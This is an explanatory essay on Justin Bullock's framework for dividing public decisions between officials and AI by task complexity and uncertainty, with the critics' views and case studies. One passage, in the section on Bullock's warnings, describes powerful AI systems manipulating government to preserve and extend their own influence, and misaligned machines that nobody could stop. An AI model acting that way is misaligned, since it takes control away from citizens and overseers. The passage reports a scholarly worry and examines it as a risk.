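# Justin Bullock's framework for AI and bureaucratic discretion: task complexity, uncertainty and who should decide

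## Discretion in public offices before AI, 1980 to 2018

Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, began writing about artificial intelligence in government while at Texas A&M University's Bush School of Government and Public Service. His framework addresses whether a human official or an AI system should make a public decision. The answer depends largely on the task's complexity and uncertainty. Complexity is the number of factors the decision must take into account and the number of links between them. Uncertainty is the extent to which nobody can know the facts or predict the results when the decision is made.

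Bullock's framework builds on some forty years of argument about discretion, the room an official has to judge how a rule or policy applies to a case. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives an example from the Dutch office that once awarded student grants. A grant depended on the parents' income, but some parents were small shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, so the official had to estimate their income. Another official might have made a different estimate, and the student would have received a different grant.

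Officials also used this freedom unfairly. They sometimes awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department, seeing a student arrive by car, would decide that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

### Lipsky and the street-level bureaucrat

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) gave the name "street-level bureaucrats" to public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in their work, such as teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and welfare clerks. An agency is a street-level bureaucracy if these employees make up a large share of its workforce. Lipsky's central claim was that they make policy as well as carry it out. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but what citizens receive results from the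 many small decisions street-level bureaucrats make.

Officials always make those decisions with too few resources, and when an agency adds more, demand rises to use them up. Goals are vague or in conflict, good performance is hard to measure, and most clients have nowhere else to go. Lipsky cites one observer of an American court who found that judges dealt with 72 percent of cases in a minute or less. A legal services lawyer responsible for 80 to 100 clients might be actively working on only a dozen of their cases. Officials cope by inventing shortcuts. They sort clients into types and treat everyone of the same type alike, which can be a fair way to handle large numbers of people but can also amount to stereotyping.

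Lipsky thought it close to impossible to replace judgment with better rules in much of the work. Some situations are too complicated for instructions. For example, no police officer can carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Other tasks call for a response to the particular person, since the public wants a judge to notice the unusual offender and a teacher to notice the unusual child. Discretion also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them.

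Adding rules can even make matters worse. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that clerks could follow only the most basic ones and chose when to invoke the rest. In 1968, Boston's housing authority adopted a rule to integrate its projects racially by removing staff discretion over who lived where. Applicants were to receive offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. But employees who wanted to protect their traditional clients still exercised discretion by telling favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing.

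Lipsky wrote that discretion in front-line work is a matter of degree, and that a patrol officer on traffic duty exercises little of it. He expected discretion to last wherever tasks remained complex and people thought human intervention necessary. He also judged that society was not prepared to let machines make decisions about people.

### Simon and the limits of judgment

Lipsky's account explains why officials have to use judgment. To explain how good that judgment can be, scholars of administration draw on the economist Herbert Simon. In *Rationality, bounded*, Simon (2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes into account the decision-maker's limits of knowledge and computational capacity. He was arguing against the standard economic model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, in which a decision-maker knows every available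 option, foresees what each would lead to, and can calculate which is best. Real people lack the information and computing power to do this. According to EBSCO's *Bounded Rationality*, they settle for a choice that is good enough and rely on habit and past experience to find it.

The grants official has a pile of other files. She remembers a few similar families, notices whatever stands out in this one, and accepts the first estimate of the shopkeeper's income that seems reasonable, rather than listing every possible figure and weighing the evidence for each. This is not irrational. With accounts missing and only an afternoon to decide, it may be the only way to reach an answer, and someone who has seen many shopkeepers will often come close. But memory and attention are selective, and the same habit can just as easily lead her to assume that girls need less money.

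Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*, a summary of Bullock's 2019 essay, attributes to him the view that people have all the abilities that complex administrative tasks require, yet apply the law imperfectly because of cognitive bias, error and subjectivity. Anyone arguing for a machine therefore has to show both that people fail and that the machine can do what their mental shortcuts were good for.

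### From the street to the screen to the system

Computers had been changing some of these offices for more than a decade when Lipsky's book appeared. Bovens and Zouridis traced this change in two Dutch agencies and divided it into three stages.

The student grants office began as a street-level bureaucracy. Officials knew many of their applicants, sometimes telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and decided each case on its circumstances. The main check on these decisions was a superior's signature.

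Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forces an office to standardise the steps before it. A standard decision letter needs fixed categories of decision, which need fixed criteria, which determine what information to collect. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail. Form processors replaced the officials and typed in what students had written, while software calculated and printed the result. This is a screen-level bureaucracy, an agency whose staff handle cases mainly through a computer system that structures their choices. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

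From about 1996 the office began to lose its form processors too. Students entered their own data, and the system drew income figures from the tax authorities and personal details from the municipalities. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides routine cases from beginning to end.

The handling of traffic fines changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could write a ticket or just give a warning. If the driver did not pay, a prosecutor could reduce the fine or drop the case, and a judge might look at it after that. Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency sends out a fixed fine. The new law removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing.

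The comparison below condenses the one that Bovens and Zouridis drew up, with a last row added to show where discretion sits.

| | Street level | Screen level | System level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive: they store data | Leading: they assess cases | Decisive: they run the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None in routine cases |
| Backbone of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
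| Legal rules | Open | Detailed | Detailed |
| Where discretion sits | With the official who handles the case | A little with the official, the rest in the software's design | With the people who design the system |

In a system-level bureaucracy, the hundreds of case managers are gone and three groups of staff remain. The first designs and maintains the data process, and includes legal specialists as well as programmers. The second consists of the managers who control production. The third connects citizens to the system, and consists of information officers, help-desk workers, and the lawyers who handle complaints and objections.

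Discretion has moved from clerks to the people who design the software. Statutes contain vague terms, and someone has to turn them into something a program can calculate. Bovens and Zouridis argue that this makes system designers and their legal colleagues the new policy makers, much as Lipsky's clerks had been. The designers of the student grants system, for example, translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, but an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A grants official who misread the rule would have wronged her own applicants, whereas a misreading in the software affects everyone to whom the rule applies, none of whom the designer ever meets.

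Bovens and Zouridis saw gains in the change, such as an end to officials looking out of the window to see who had come by car. They cite a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply encoded legal rules) supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level office, with a person still nominally in charge, might be the worst of the three arrangements. At the system level, they worried about rigidity, because a program that allows no exceptions can also be arbitrary. Their remedies included hardship clauses for cases the algorithm does not fit, and public access to the decision trees.

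They limited their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether it would extend to teaching, nursing or policing. The kind of law also matters, because a statute in if/then form translates easily into code, while one that only lists the interests an official must weigh does not.

### Do computers remove front-line discretion?

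Other scholars doubted that discretion had left the front line. *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), a review of the research, distinguishes the "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or eliminates front-line discretion, from the "enablement thesis", that it gives workers and citizens additional resources for action. The more sceptical scholars treat the computer as one of several influences on discretion.

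Université Laval lists four objections to the curtailment thesis. One is that it relies on technological determinism, the assumption that a given machine has the same effect wherever an agency installs it. This objection seems only half fair to Bovens and Zouridis, who wrote that even a large agency would make the transition only if legal experts and system designers, backed by efficiency-minded managers, formed a dominant coalition.

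Critics also object that the thesis defines discretion too narrowly, by counting only the power to grant or refuse. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, finds that the concept has many facets. A form processor who cannot change an award may still decide how hard to chase a missing document or whether to explain the appeal procedure.

The evidence is also limited because both Dutch agencies handled standard cases in bulk. We can learn little from them about schools or hospitals, where, as Hupe points out elsewhere, teachers and nurses still deal with people face to face.

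Finally, supporters of the thesis have shown little interest in what front-line workers do with the technology. This is where critics have their best evidence, some of which comes from the supporters themselves. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report a 2004 study in which inspectors behaved strategically to protect their freedom from a new enforcement system. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that officials in system-level agencies kept room for interpretation, and that information technology had concealed their discretion without removing it. Workers who cannot overrule a program can still choose what to type into it, a method similar to that of Lipsky's housing clerks.

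Yet the curtailment thesis is close to the truth for some tasks. Zouridis and colleagues found that computers decided 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014, and some 90 percent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year. Officials handled the rest, such as cases involving suspected fraud or a child born abroad, and software usually selected these cases for them.

The two camps were, to a fair extent, looking at different jobs. Calculating child benefit and calming a fight in a bar both count as street-level work in Lipsky's sense, but only the benefit calculation reduces to arithmetic on registered data. This difference suggests asking about the task before the technology, though Northcott (2025), in *Automating street‐level discretion*, still calls it unclear how far digitalisation affects the discretion of street-level bureaucrats.

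### Bullock's question in 2018

The Dutch systems applied formulas that people had written, which is why Bovens and Zouridis could trace discretion to those people. Modern AI systems can instead learn patterns from data and form their own rules for interpreting new information. Narrow AI learns a small set of tasks with a well-defined goal, such as flagging tax returns that may be fraudulent. General AI, which was still hypothetical in 2018, would match or exceed skilled humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

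Bullock brought this technology into the older debate with a conference paper he presented on 20 July 2018. Bullock (2018), in *Reforming Administration*, begins from the shift that Bovens and Zouridis had described and predicts another just as dramatic. He suggested that intelligent machines might soon be the best means of making administrative decisions at both street level and system level. The system-level suggestion is the bolder one. Bovens and Zouridis had described discretion moving from the clerk to the designer, who was still a person, and Bullock was asking whether the designer's choices might pass to a machine as well.

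Bullock planned to compare the strengths and weaknesses of human discretion, as understood in psychology, neuroscience and the administrative sciences, with recent advances in machine learning. He treated the choice between human and machine discretion as a matter of tradeoffs. For example, a machine doesn't get tired or make assumptions about who can sew, but it may be unable to handle the case of a shopkeeper without accounts. Bullock asked which set of tradeoffs would lead to a more effective and sustainable government.

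## Bullock's 2019 essay: sorting tasks by complexity and uncertainty

In "Artificial Intelligence, Discretion, and Bureaucracy", published in the *American Review of Public Administration* in 2019, Bullock argued that AI best suits tasks with very low complexity and uncertainty, and that people should keep tasks with very high levels of both. This account relies on Université Laval's summary and on later papers in which Bullock restated the argument.

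The essay is theoretical and includes no trial in which officials and machines decided the same cases, so the only support for its rule is Bullock's reasoning.

### From intelligence to tasks

Bullock begins by describing how an official uses discretion. She considers the circumstances of a case, including whatever is complicated or unknown, and decides. He regards this as a use of intelligence, so machines may be able to exercise discretion too. In his view, computers had already helped officials use their judgment better, and AI was now moving beyond simple data entry into the analysis that officials do themselves.

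However, human and artificial intelligence are good at different things. *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, which Bullock wrote with Matthew Young and Jesse Lecy, describes weaknesses of human discretion, such as officials steering lucrative contracts to political allies and the cost of paying people to process permit applications that need only a little judgment. AI could be more accurate and consistent, harder to corrupt, and cheaper.

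Machines do worse when a case is unlike anything in their training data. In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) call an algorithm inflexible if it cannot reflect on a new feature of a case when it makes a decision. Engineers can retrain it after a mistake, but by then someone has already received the wrong decision.

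*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) attributes uncertainty to missing information about the problem or the available actions, and to a poor understanding of how the problem works and what each action would do. Uncertainty makes both people and machines slower and less accurate. But people can still fall back on the shortcuts of bounded rationality, and some researchers have concluded that greater uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping a person involved.

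The argument for giving complex tasks to people seems weaker. People have a wider range of abilities than narrow AI, but a large number of linked factors can overwhelm their memory. A tax inspector may lose track of forty interlocking rules that a computer would apply without forgetting any. Complexity favours people mainly when nobody can write the factors down or collect enough past cases for a machine to learn from.

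Bullock concludes from this comparison that each task should go to whichever kind of intelligence fits it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) restate this rule for narrow AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. In their version, a system should decide alone only when the decision is clear, repeatable and fairly simple. In more complex work, it should gather and analyse data to support a person's decision. People and machines therefore both take part in the wide range of tasks between the two extremes.

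### The clear cases

Fining a driver who runs a red light is an easy task for a machine. The camera has to establish that the light was red, that the car crossed the line, and the car's number plate. Sensors can record all three, and the law fixes the fine. An official's opinion of the driver would add little except a chance of favouritism, which Bullock hoped digital decisions could remove.

A student loan application involves more factors, but the law can list them, and public registers contain much of the information needed. Most applications are therefore simple and certain enough for software. An application from the child of the shopkeeper without accounts is an exception, although it uses the same form as the rest. An agency that follows Bullock's rule therefore has to sort individual cases as well as kinds of task, and someone has to identify the exceptions. If software identifies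 them, it is already exercising some judgment under uncertainty.

Police officers and firefighters are at the other end. Suppose an officer goes to a flat after neighbours report shouting. She doesn't know who lives there, whether anyone is hurt, or whether there is a weapon. Learning any one of these facts would change how she interprets the others, and her actions will affect how the people inside behave. A computer can help by showing her records of earlier calls to the address. In Bullock's account, technology can expand discretion in this kind of work, but it restricts and automates the discretion of staff who manage a library or process loans.

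Even traffic enforcement can require judgment. Bullock and colleagues discuss the rolling stop, in which a driver slows down at an empty junction without fully stopping. American law forbids it but lets traffic officers judge when it matters. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the software update was subject to a federal safety recall. Sensors can detect every rolling stop, so a machine could punish them all.

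Determining whether the car stopped is a task of low complexity and uncertainty, but police officers had also been deciding whether the driver deserved a fine, which is harder. An agency can make a task look fit for automation by leaving out the hard part. Bullock and colleagues do see a possible benefit in strict enforcement, because it may expose badly written laws and push legislators to fix them.

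### The mixed cases

Complexity and uncertainty do not always rise together. Neither Université Laval's summary nor Bullock's restatements settle what should happen when one is high and the other low, so the two cases here are illustrations, not Bullock's own examples. Their details come from *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021), law professor Bell's study of AI in American federal agencies.

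To decide some disability claims, the US Social Security Administration has to work out whether the national economy has enough jobs that the claimant could do. This task is complex because the answer depends on the whole labour market, but it is fairly predictable because the agency treats the answer as the same for everyone of a given age, education and physical capacity. So in 1978 the agency put the answers in a grid, with a yes or no for each combination, and it was still using the grid in 2021. Automation looks reasonable for this task despite its complexity. A learning system could take more factors into account, and Bell expects such fine-grained criteria to lead to fewer wrong decisions.

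The other task is simple but unpredictable. A manager and an employee give different accounts of a conversation, and a labour board must decide whether the employer punished the employee for union activity. The board has few factors to weigh, but it has no direct access to the crucial fact. Bell compares this to a screensaver that is blue 90 percent of the time. That frequency is a good basis for predicting the screensaver's colour tomorrow, but a poor one for deciding what colour it was at 9.33 last night, when a witness was looking at the screen.

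Bell thought the algorithms of 2021 would be little help with such disputes. Newer language models can read testimony and compare it with documents, but neither they nor a human judge can recover a conversation that nobody recorded. One reason to leave the decision to a person is that somebody should be accountable for believing one side over the other.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
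| **Low complexity** | Red-light violation: Bullock's rule favours automation | Conflicting accounts of a conversation: unsettled, though a person seems the better choice |
| **High complexity** | Jobs available to a disabled claimant: unsettled, though automation seems reasonable | Police or fire emergency: Bullock's rule favours a person, with support from computers |

If these examples are representative, uncertainty should matter more than complexity. An agency can often handle complexity by collecting data and working out answers in advance, but some facts stay unknown however much computing power it buys.

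### Bullock's warnings

Bullock thought that even an easy task could be unsafe to hand over to AI. Université Laval lists several properties that make AI both useful and dangerous in government. AI is efficient, scales easily, spreads quickly and can outperform people. It can also increase anonymity and psychological distance, and it still has unsolved problems.

The warning about scale applies most to the simple, high-volume tasks that the rule assigns to machines. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the US Internal Revenue Service, whose software automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The software targets these returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules, which is partly why claimants face so many audits, with a disproportionate effect on Black single mothers. Wealthy people's tax affairs are too complicated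 to automate this way. Each audit might pass Bullock's test on its own, but an agency that automates only the simple cases can end up auditing the poor more than the rich.

The Dutch grants office illustrates psychological distance. Unlike the officials who had telephoned students, the designers who later wrote the rules into software did not know whom they were refusing. Bullock and his co-authors went on to connect AI with administrative evil, which is serious harm done by organisations whose members may think they are only doing their jobs.

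The unsolved problems concern systems that learn beyond their original programming. Designers would have to give these systems well-defined goals and make the systems' values match their own. They would also have to build systems that can detect small changes in a situation and respond quickly without supervision. An agency that achieved only the quick response would have a capable machine with the wrong aims that nobody could stop in time. Bullock also accepted that a system's designers might be AI programs.

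At its extreme, this is a worry about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bullock and colleagues later described how people might lose control within government if powerful AI systems manipulated it to preserve and extend their own influence.

### Reasons, review and rights

Some critics think that complexity and uncertainty are the wrong things to ask about first. Bell argues that the law may forbid an agency to leave a decision to a machine even when the machine could make it easily. Under American administrative law, agencies are expected to judge people individually by criteria announced beforehand. Regulations must be rationally connected to their purpose, and outsiders must be able to review agencies' decisions. Machine learning makes these requirements harder to meet because it finds correlations that even its programmers may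 be unable to explain.

Bell imagines an algorithm that links accidents among long-haul truck drivers to their credit scores, certain genetic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. An agency could turn the correlation into a grid and use it to grant licences. The grid would be simple to apply and would leave no doubt about the result. Yet Bell expects courts to reject it unless the agency could explain why these traits make someone a dangerous driver. The grid would also give drivers a reason to improve their credit scores instead of their driving.

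He draws a similar lesson from *Allentown Mack*, a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court faulted the National Labor Relations Board for announcing one standard of proof and applying a stricter one. An algorithm may also consistently apply a hidden standard that differs from the published one.

Human officials are not transparent either. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an official can be so expert that even her own managers cannot properly oversee her decisions. Outside review gives agencies an incentive to build paper trails that will survive a challenge, whether or not the decisions are good. AI models can now also write out reasons on request, though Bullock and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how faithfully those reasons reflect the model's actual reasoning. Bell's objection is therefore strongest against systems whose real criteria nobody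 can state, and weaker against the disability grid, which anyone can read.

Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, treats the choice of who should decide as a constitutional question. He argues that some decisions must remain under human control because they affect fairness, equity or rights. Algorithms rely on statistical regularities, which can obscure who is responsible, mishandle unusual cases and weaken a citizen's claim to individual consideration. He proposes a "centaur" model, in which AI supports officials without replacing them, so that citizens can still get an explanation and appeal the decision.

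In practice this resembles the decision support that Bullock recommends for harder tasks, but he and Anastasopoulos disagree about where it should begin. If an agency stops a family's housing benefit because a form arrived a day late, the decision only requires comparing two dates, so under Bullock's rule a machine would make it. Anastasopoulos could object that the family may lose its home and that someone should hear why the form was late. Bullock might answer that the possibility of a good excuse makes the task uncertain. But the agency would then have to consider what the family could lose before deciding how much uncertainty to tolerate, and neither complexity nor uncertainty measures this loss.

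### Uniform decision-makers

In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) compares AI in government to a street-level bureaucrat and asks what moral character it has. She argues that AI systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and that their spread can make the moral dispositions within an agency too similar. Her argument questions one of the main attractions of automation, its supposed neutrality, which many writers take for granted.

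The old Dutch grants office was unfair, but it shows what might be lost when the same indifferent software handles every file. A mixed staff includes people who will notice hardship that their colleagues overlook, or object when a policy seems cruel.

Indifference probably does little harm when the task is issuing a red-light fine, and Bullock already keeps people in charge of emergencies. Vredenburgh's worry applies more to the tasks in between, and to agencies that automate one task after another. Each step may be sensible by itself, but together they could remove most of the people whose differing attitudes had shaped the agency's work, and an agency will not see this if it evaluates each task separately.

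### Where the uncertainty goes

Pääkkönen and colleagues support Bullock's link between uncertainty and human judgment, drawing on the sociologist Michel Crozier. In the 1960s Crozier described a French state monopoly that tried to govern its factories by strict rules. Despite the rules, machines broke down unpredictably, and only the maintenance workers knew how to fix them. Those workers gained power over everyone else because they could decide how and when to make repairs.

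Pääkkönen and colleagues likewise expect that as automation grows, discretion will concentrate wherever uncertainty remains. They distinguish uncertainty from risk, which people can express as a probability. An agency uses algorithms to turn uncertainty into risk, but new and marginal cases always leave some uncertainty that someone has to deal with.

They apply this idea to other researchers' studies. Angèle Christin found judges in American courts ignoring, manipulating or openly criticising software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Virginia Eubanks studied a system in Los Angeles that ranked homeless people for housing by their answers to a standard survey. The ranking was automatic, but the workers who collected the answers recorded them differently, and some judged applicants by their attitude, so discretion had moved from allocating housing to filling in the survey.

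As Bullock would expect, people do end up handling what machines cannot. But the Los Angeles system complicates his rule by showing that an agency can automate the step that looks certain and push the uncertainty into another step, where nobody is looking for it. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Canada's public register of government AI systems. Some entries stress efficiency over limitations, which leaves human officers to resolve the difficult cases after the software has issued a confident classification. The register shows how agencies present their systems, not how officers use them, so it is weaker evidence than the Los Angeles fieldwork. Both suggest that an agency should examine the whole process, and check it again once the software is in use.

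### How far Bullock can answer

Bullock can reply that he never meant the task to be considered in isolation, and his later work supports him on organisations. In a 2020 article with Young and Yi-Fan Wang, he relates AI's effect on discretion to both the task and its organisational context. The 2025 paper also refers to earlier advice to consider how well AI fits an agency's form as well as how much discretion a task requires. Considering the organisation gives him a partial answer to Vredenburgh, because an agency could decide to keep a varied staff even where software would be cheaper. It also allows him to account for how discretion moves within an automated system.

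The reply is less convincing on law. A statute's wording affects how complex a task is, and Bullock can account for this without changing his rule. But Bell and Anastasopoulos want law and rights to limit automation even when the task is simple. Bullock and colleagues discuss transparency, accountability and responsiveness as concerns about using AI, but not as part of the test that sorts tasks.

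The critics' limits are compatible with Bullock's rule if low complexity and low uncertainty are necessary but not sufficient for full automation. An agency could then use his test to judge whether a machine is likely to decide well, but would still have to establish whether it is allowed to let the machine decide.

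## From a typology to tools and cases, 2019 to 2022

To apply Bullock's rule, a manager has to judge how complex and how uncertain a task is, but the rule provides no scale for either. Bullock worked to make the rule usable with several co-authors, mainly Matthew Young. Young had worked in Silicon Valley for more than a decade before becoming a public administration scholar.

### Artificial discretion

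*Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, their 2019 article with Jesse Lecy, defines discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. Artificial discretion is the use of AI to support or make those decisions. A program that recommends which restaurants to inspect qualifies, unlike a database that stores case files.

The article compares human and artificial discretion as two variables change, which together determine how much discretion a task needs. Task specificity is how tightly the task confines the official's choices. Environmental complexity is how much of the surrounding situation affects the decision. Issuing a parking ticket is a narrow task in a simple setting. An officer who intervenes in a domestic dispute has procedures to follow but many more possible actions, and someone designing a new programme has hardly any fixed structure.

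A single scale is easier for managers to use, but it can hide differences between tasks. For example, the disability claims and the labour board's dispute might both fall in the middle, although only the dispute is highly uncertain. *Risk Management in the AI Era* (Bullock and Young, 2020), a guide for public managers from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, bases the degree of discretion on the task's uncertainty. That would move the disability claims towards automation and leave the dispute to a person.

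The guide also sorts tasks by their place in the organisation. The table shows the guide's examples alongside the use of AI it suggests for each degree of discretion.

| | Low discretion | Medium discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual staff** | Data entry, licences and permits | Foster care placement, sentencing, parole | Emergency response |
| **Whole organisation** | Running facilities | Hiring, performance management | Setting goals, strategic planning |
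| **Relations with other institutions** | Statutory obligations | Policy formulation | Crisis response |
| **Suggested use of AI** | Acting alone | Supporting decisions, making predictions | Producing new data, simplifying data, finding relationships |

Place matters because people constrain decisions that affect them. A road worker can fill a pothole without consulting anyone, while a new system for judging staff performance needs the cooperation of several departments. But Bullock and Young think the degree of discretion is the best guide to how an agency should use AI. They admit the three-way divisions are arbitrary. Executives have routine tasks too, and frontline staff often meet situations that no procedure covers.

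Only low-discretion tasks qualify for full automation, because an agency can specify them completely in advance. Software is then likely to be faster, cheaper and more accurate than people, partly because people make mistakes when they are bored. Tasks that require more discretion involve conflicting objectives and consequences that are harder to foresee. Bullock and Young don't claim that a machine would necessarily decide such cases worse than a person, but they expect the public to object to giving it the final say. In emergencies, the data are poor and people may die as a result of the choices made. Bullock and Young argue that people need a human being to hold accountable, whether or not the response was adequate.

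Foster care shows why better prediction may not be enough. Young, Bullock and Lecy list it among the tasks where officials predict badly and AI could help. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), which draws on a child welfare case study, divides officials' discretion into professional expertise, value judgments and mental shortcuts. A risk score could improve on the shortcuts, but someone still has to weigh a child's safety against the harm of taking her from her parents.

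The 2019 article also argues for automation because the quality of decisions varies widely from one official to another. If some parole boards are far harsher than others, this argument favours automating their decisions, but the scale allows only decision support.

Decision support can also turn into automation without anyone choosing it. Bullock and Young warn that this happens when an agency punishes staff for departing from the software's advice. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe an arrangement that avoids this in Valencia, Spain, where the regional government uses a system called SALER to detect financial irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants treat its alerts as starting points and may override them.

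### A permit application

If a café owner asked to put six tables on the pavement, for example, a manager using the scheme would first have to rate the task. The two publications classify permits differently. The IBM guide groups them with data entry as low-discretion work, while *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance* calls permit processing semi-routine work that requires some discretion.

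Either could be right, depending on the city's rules. If the café need only leave two metres of pavement clear, carry insurance and pay a fee, the clerk has nothing to judge, and software can issue the permit. If the rules also forbid tables that would unreasonably disturb the neighbours, someone must weigh the café's trade against the neighbours' sleep. The city could automate the first three checks and leave the last to an official. It could also use AI to measure the pavement from photographs, since one task can combine several uses of AI.

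The manager then compares the software with an unaided clerk on five criteria that Young, Bullock and Lecy took from the public policy scholar Lester Salamon.

To judge effectiveness, she should decide beforehand how many errors the city will tolerate, counting good applications refused as well as bad ones granted. Ideally, she would then run a controlled trial. Because clerks vary, software could do better than the city's clerks overall even if the best clerk beats it.

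The software will almost certainly be more efficient, since each extra application costs next to nothing to process, though a town with forty applications a year might never recover the cost of building it. Bullock and Young advise managers to give efficiency less weight than the other criteria, because the cheapest tool may serve the agency's purpose badly.

Assessing equity requires checking the training data. If clerks favoured cafés in wealthy districts, software that learns from their decisions will too. Bullock and Young also ask whether a tool helps disadvantaged people, which equal treatment alone may not do. They would compare the tool with the clerks' actual record rather than with perfect fairness, because the clerks would not meet that standard either.

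Manageability covers whether the city can run and supervise the system. A private supplier may keep the system's workings secret, and even the supplier may be unable to explain why the system refused a particular café.

The last criterion, political feasibility, can be hard to meet for the tasks that suit automation best, because these are often somebody's whole job and clerks' unions have good reason to resist. An AI tool that gathers data after a flood adds a new activity and doesn't threaten anyone's job, though it may raise worries about privacy or cost.

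None of this settles where automation should stop, and the 2019 article acknowledges that it is unclear at what degree of discretion AI becomes less effective than people. Like Bullock's original rule, the scale also doesn't account for how much someone stands to lose. The IBM guide refers managers to a useful supplement, Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sorts decisions into four levels by their effect on people's rights, well-being and economic interests. The lowest level covers effects that are small or brief and reversible, the highest covers permanent ones, and each level has a minimum standard of review. For example, stopping a family's housing benefit over a late form would need little discretion but could still require careful review.

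### Bryan and Syracuse

The guide's two case studies come from cities near the authors' universities. In September 2018 the council of Bryan, Texas, approved a trial of self-driving electric trolleys with engineers from Texas A&M. The trolleys drove a route of about eight blocks at seven to ten miles an hour. Each carried up to four passengers and two safety workers who could take control at any time. Rides began in late October, paused for much of December and January, and then ran until the spring. The city surveyed residents online about their views.

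Bullock and Young call this a successful approach to managing risk. The precautions were sensible, since a vehicle moving at that speed on a short route is unlikely to seriously hurt anyone. But the researchers were still analysing the data from the first phase, so we can't tell from this case whether the trolleys improved transport or could have run without the safety workers.

Syracuse, New York, was preparing for autonomous vehicles and AI-assisted decision-making but had neither yet. The city had been renting its streetlights from its electricity company for more than a million dollars a year, and a change in state law allowed it to buy them back. It began fitting networked lights that could carry weather and air pollution sensors, and leased space on them to Verizon for a 5G network. Officials planned an outside panel to assess future AI systems and said they did not intend to use facial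 recognition in security cameras or police body cameras.

When residents feared that 5G would cause cancer, the council postponed its vote, published the scientific evidence against the claim and then approved the contract. Bullock and Young present this as proof that open decision-making is valuable. It is a fair example of how a city can win consent for new infrastructure. But neither city was using AI to decide a resident's case, so neither example tests the central claim about discretion.

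### Experiments with public employees

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, came closer to a test by asking public employees which decisions they thought an algorithm could make fairly. She measured procedural justice, or how fair people think the process is, whatever they think of the result.

Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale* describes the design of the experiments. In the first, 109 Dutch public employees each read a simple and a complex scenario, both with the same division of work between manager and algorithm. In the second, 126 British employees saw every division of work. Simple decisions included setting an employee's daily expenses, and complex ones included appraising someone's performance.

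Nagtegaal found that for simple decisions, employees thought the process was fairer when an algorithm was used, because they saw managers as biased. For complex decisions, they preferred a manager, alone or with an algorithm's help, to an algorithm alone. Adding an algorithm to a manager's complex decision could even make the process seem fairer.

This is close to the division Bullock recommends, and it supports his expectation that people will resist handing over harder decisions. It is weaker evidence for his claim that machines would decide them worse, because the participants rated fairness, not accuracy. The experiments also did not separate technical complexity from disagreement about values, and performance appraisal involves both. The participants worked in offices and customer service, so the results may not apply to police officers or nurses.

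Citizens' views may also differ from those of staff. Sanchez Velez (2025) studied citizens' views in *Legit or Not?*, using an experiment on Dutch local government. The 164 participants responded to scenarios designed to test how task complexity and human involvement affect legitimacy.

An article honoured in the Public Management Research Association's Beryl Radin Award offers some support for the middle of Bullock and Young's scale. It examines how AI and public managers' judgment together produce better decisions than either alone.

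### Auditing and policing

In 2020 Bullock, Young and Wang moved from studying single tasks to studying whole agencies. They compared the use of AI in health insurance auditing and in policing, two very different kinds of work, and related them to the spectrum from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. They wanted to know how an agency's form affects what AI does to discretion, and how AI changes that form.

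They found the effect on discretion to be "nonlinear and nonmonotonic" along that line. This means that equal steps towards the system level bring unequal changes in the effect, which at some point switches between growing and shrinking. A manager therefore can't assume that a slightly more automated agency will lose slightly more discretion to AI.

Bullock and colleagues later restated the result less formally, saying that AI has a more pronounced effect where an agency already limits discretion systematically, and a more dynamic one where discretion is central to how well staff do their jobs. For instance, if an audit office received insurance claims in standard codes, software that selects the suspicious ones could take over much of the remaining judgment. If a police force used predictions to choose where officers patrol, the officers would lose that choice but arrive with more information,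 and they would still have to decide how to handle each encounter.

Bullock, Young and Wang also concluded that AI may speed an agency's move to the system level, even if the agency had resisted such changes before. Their conclusion suggests that policing might at least partly follow the path of student grants, a question Bovens and Zouridis had left open.

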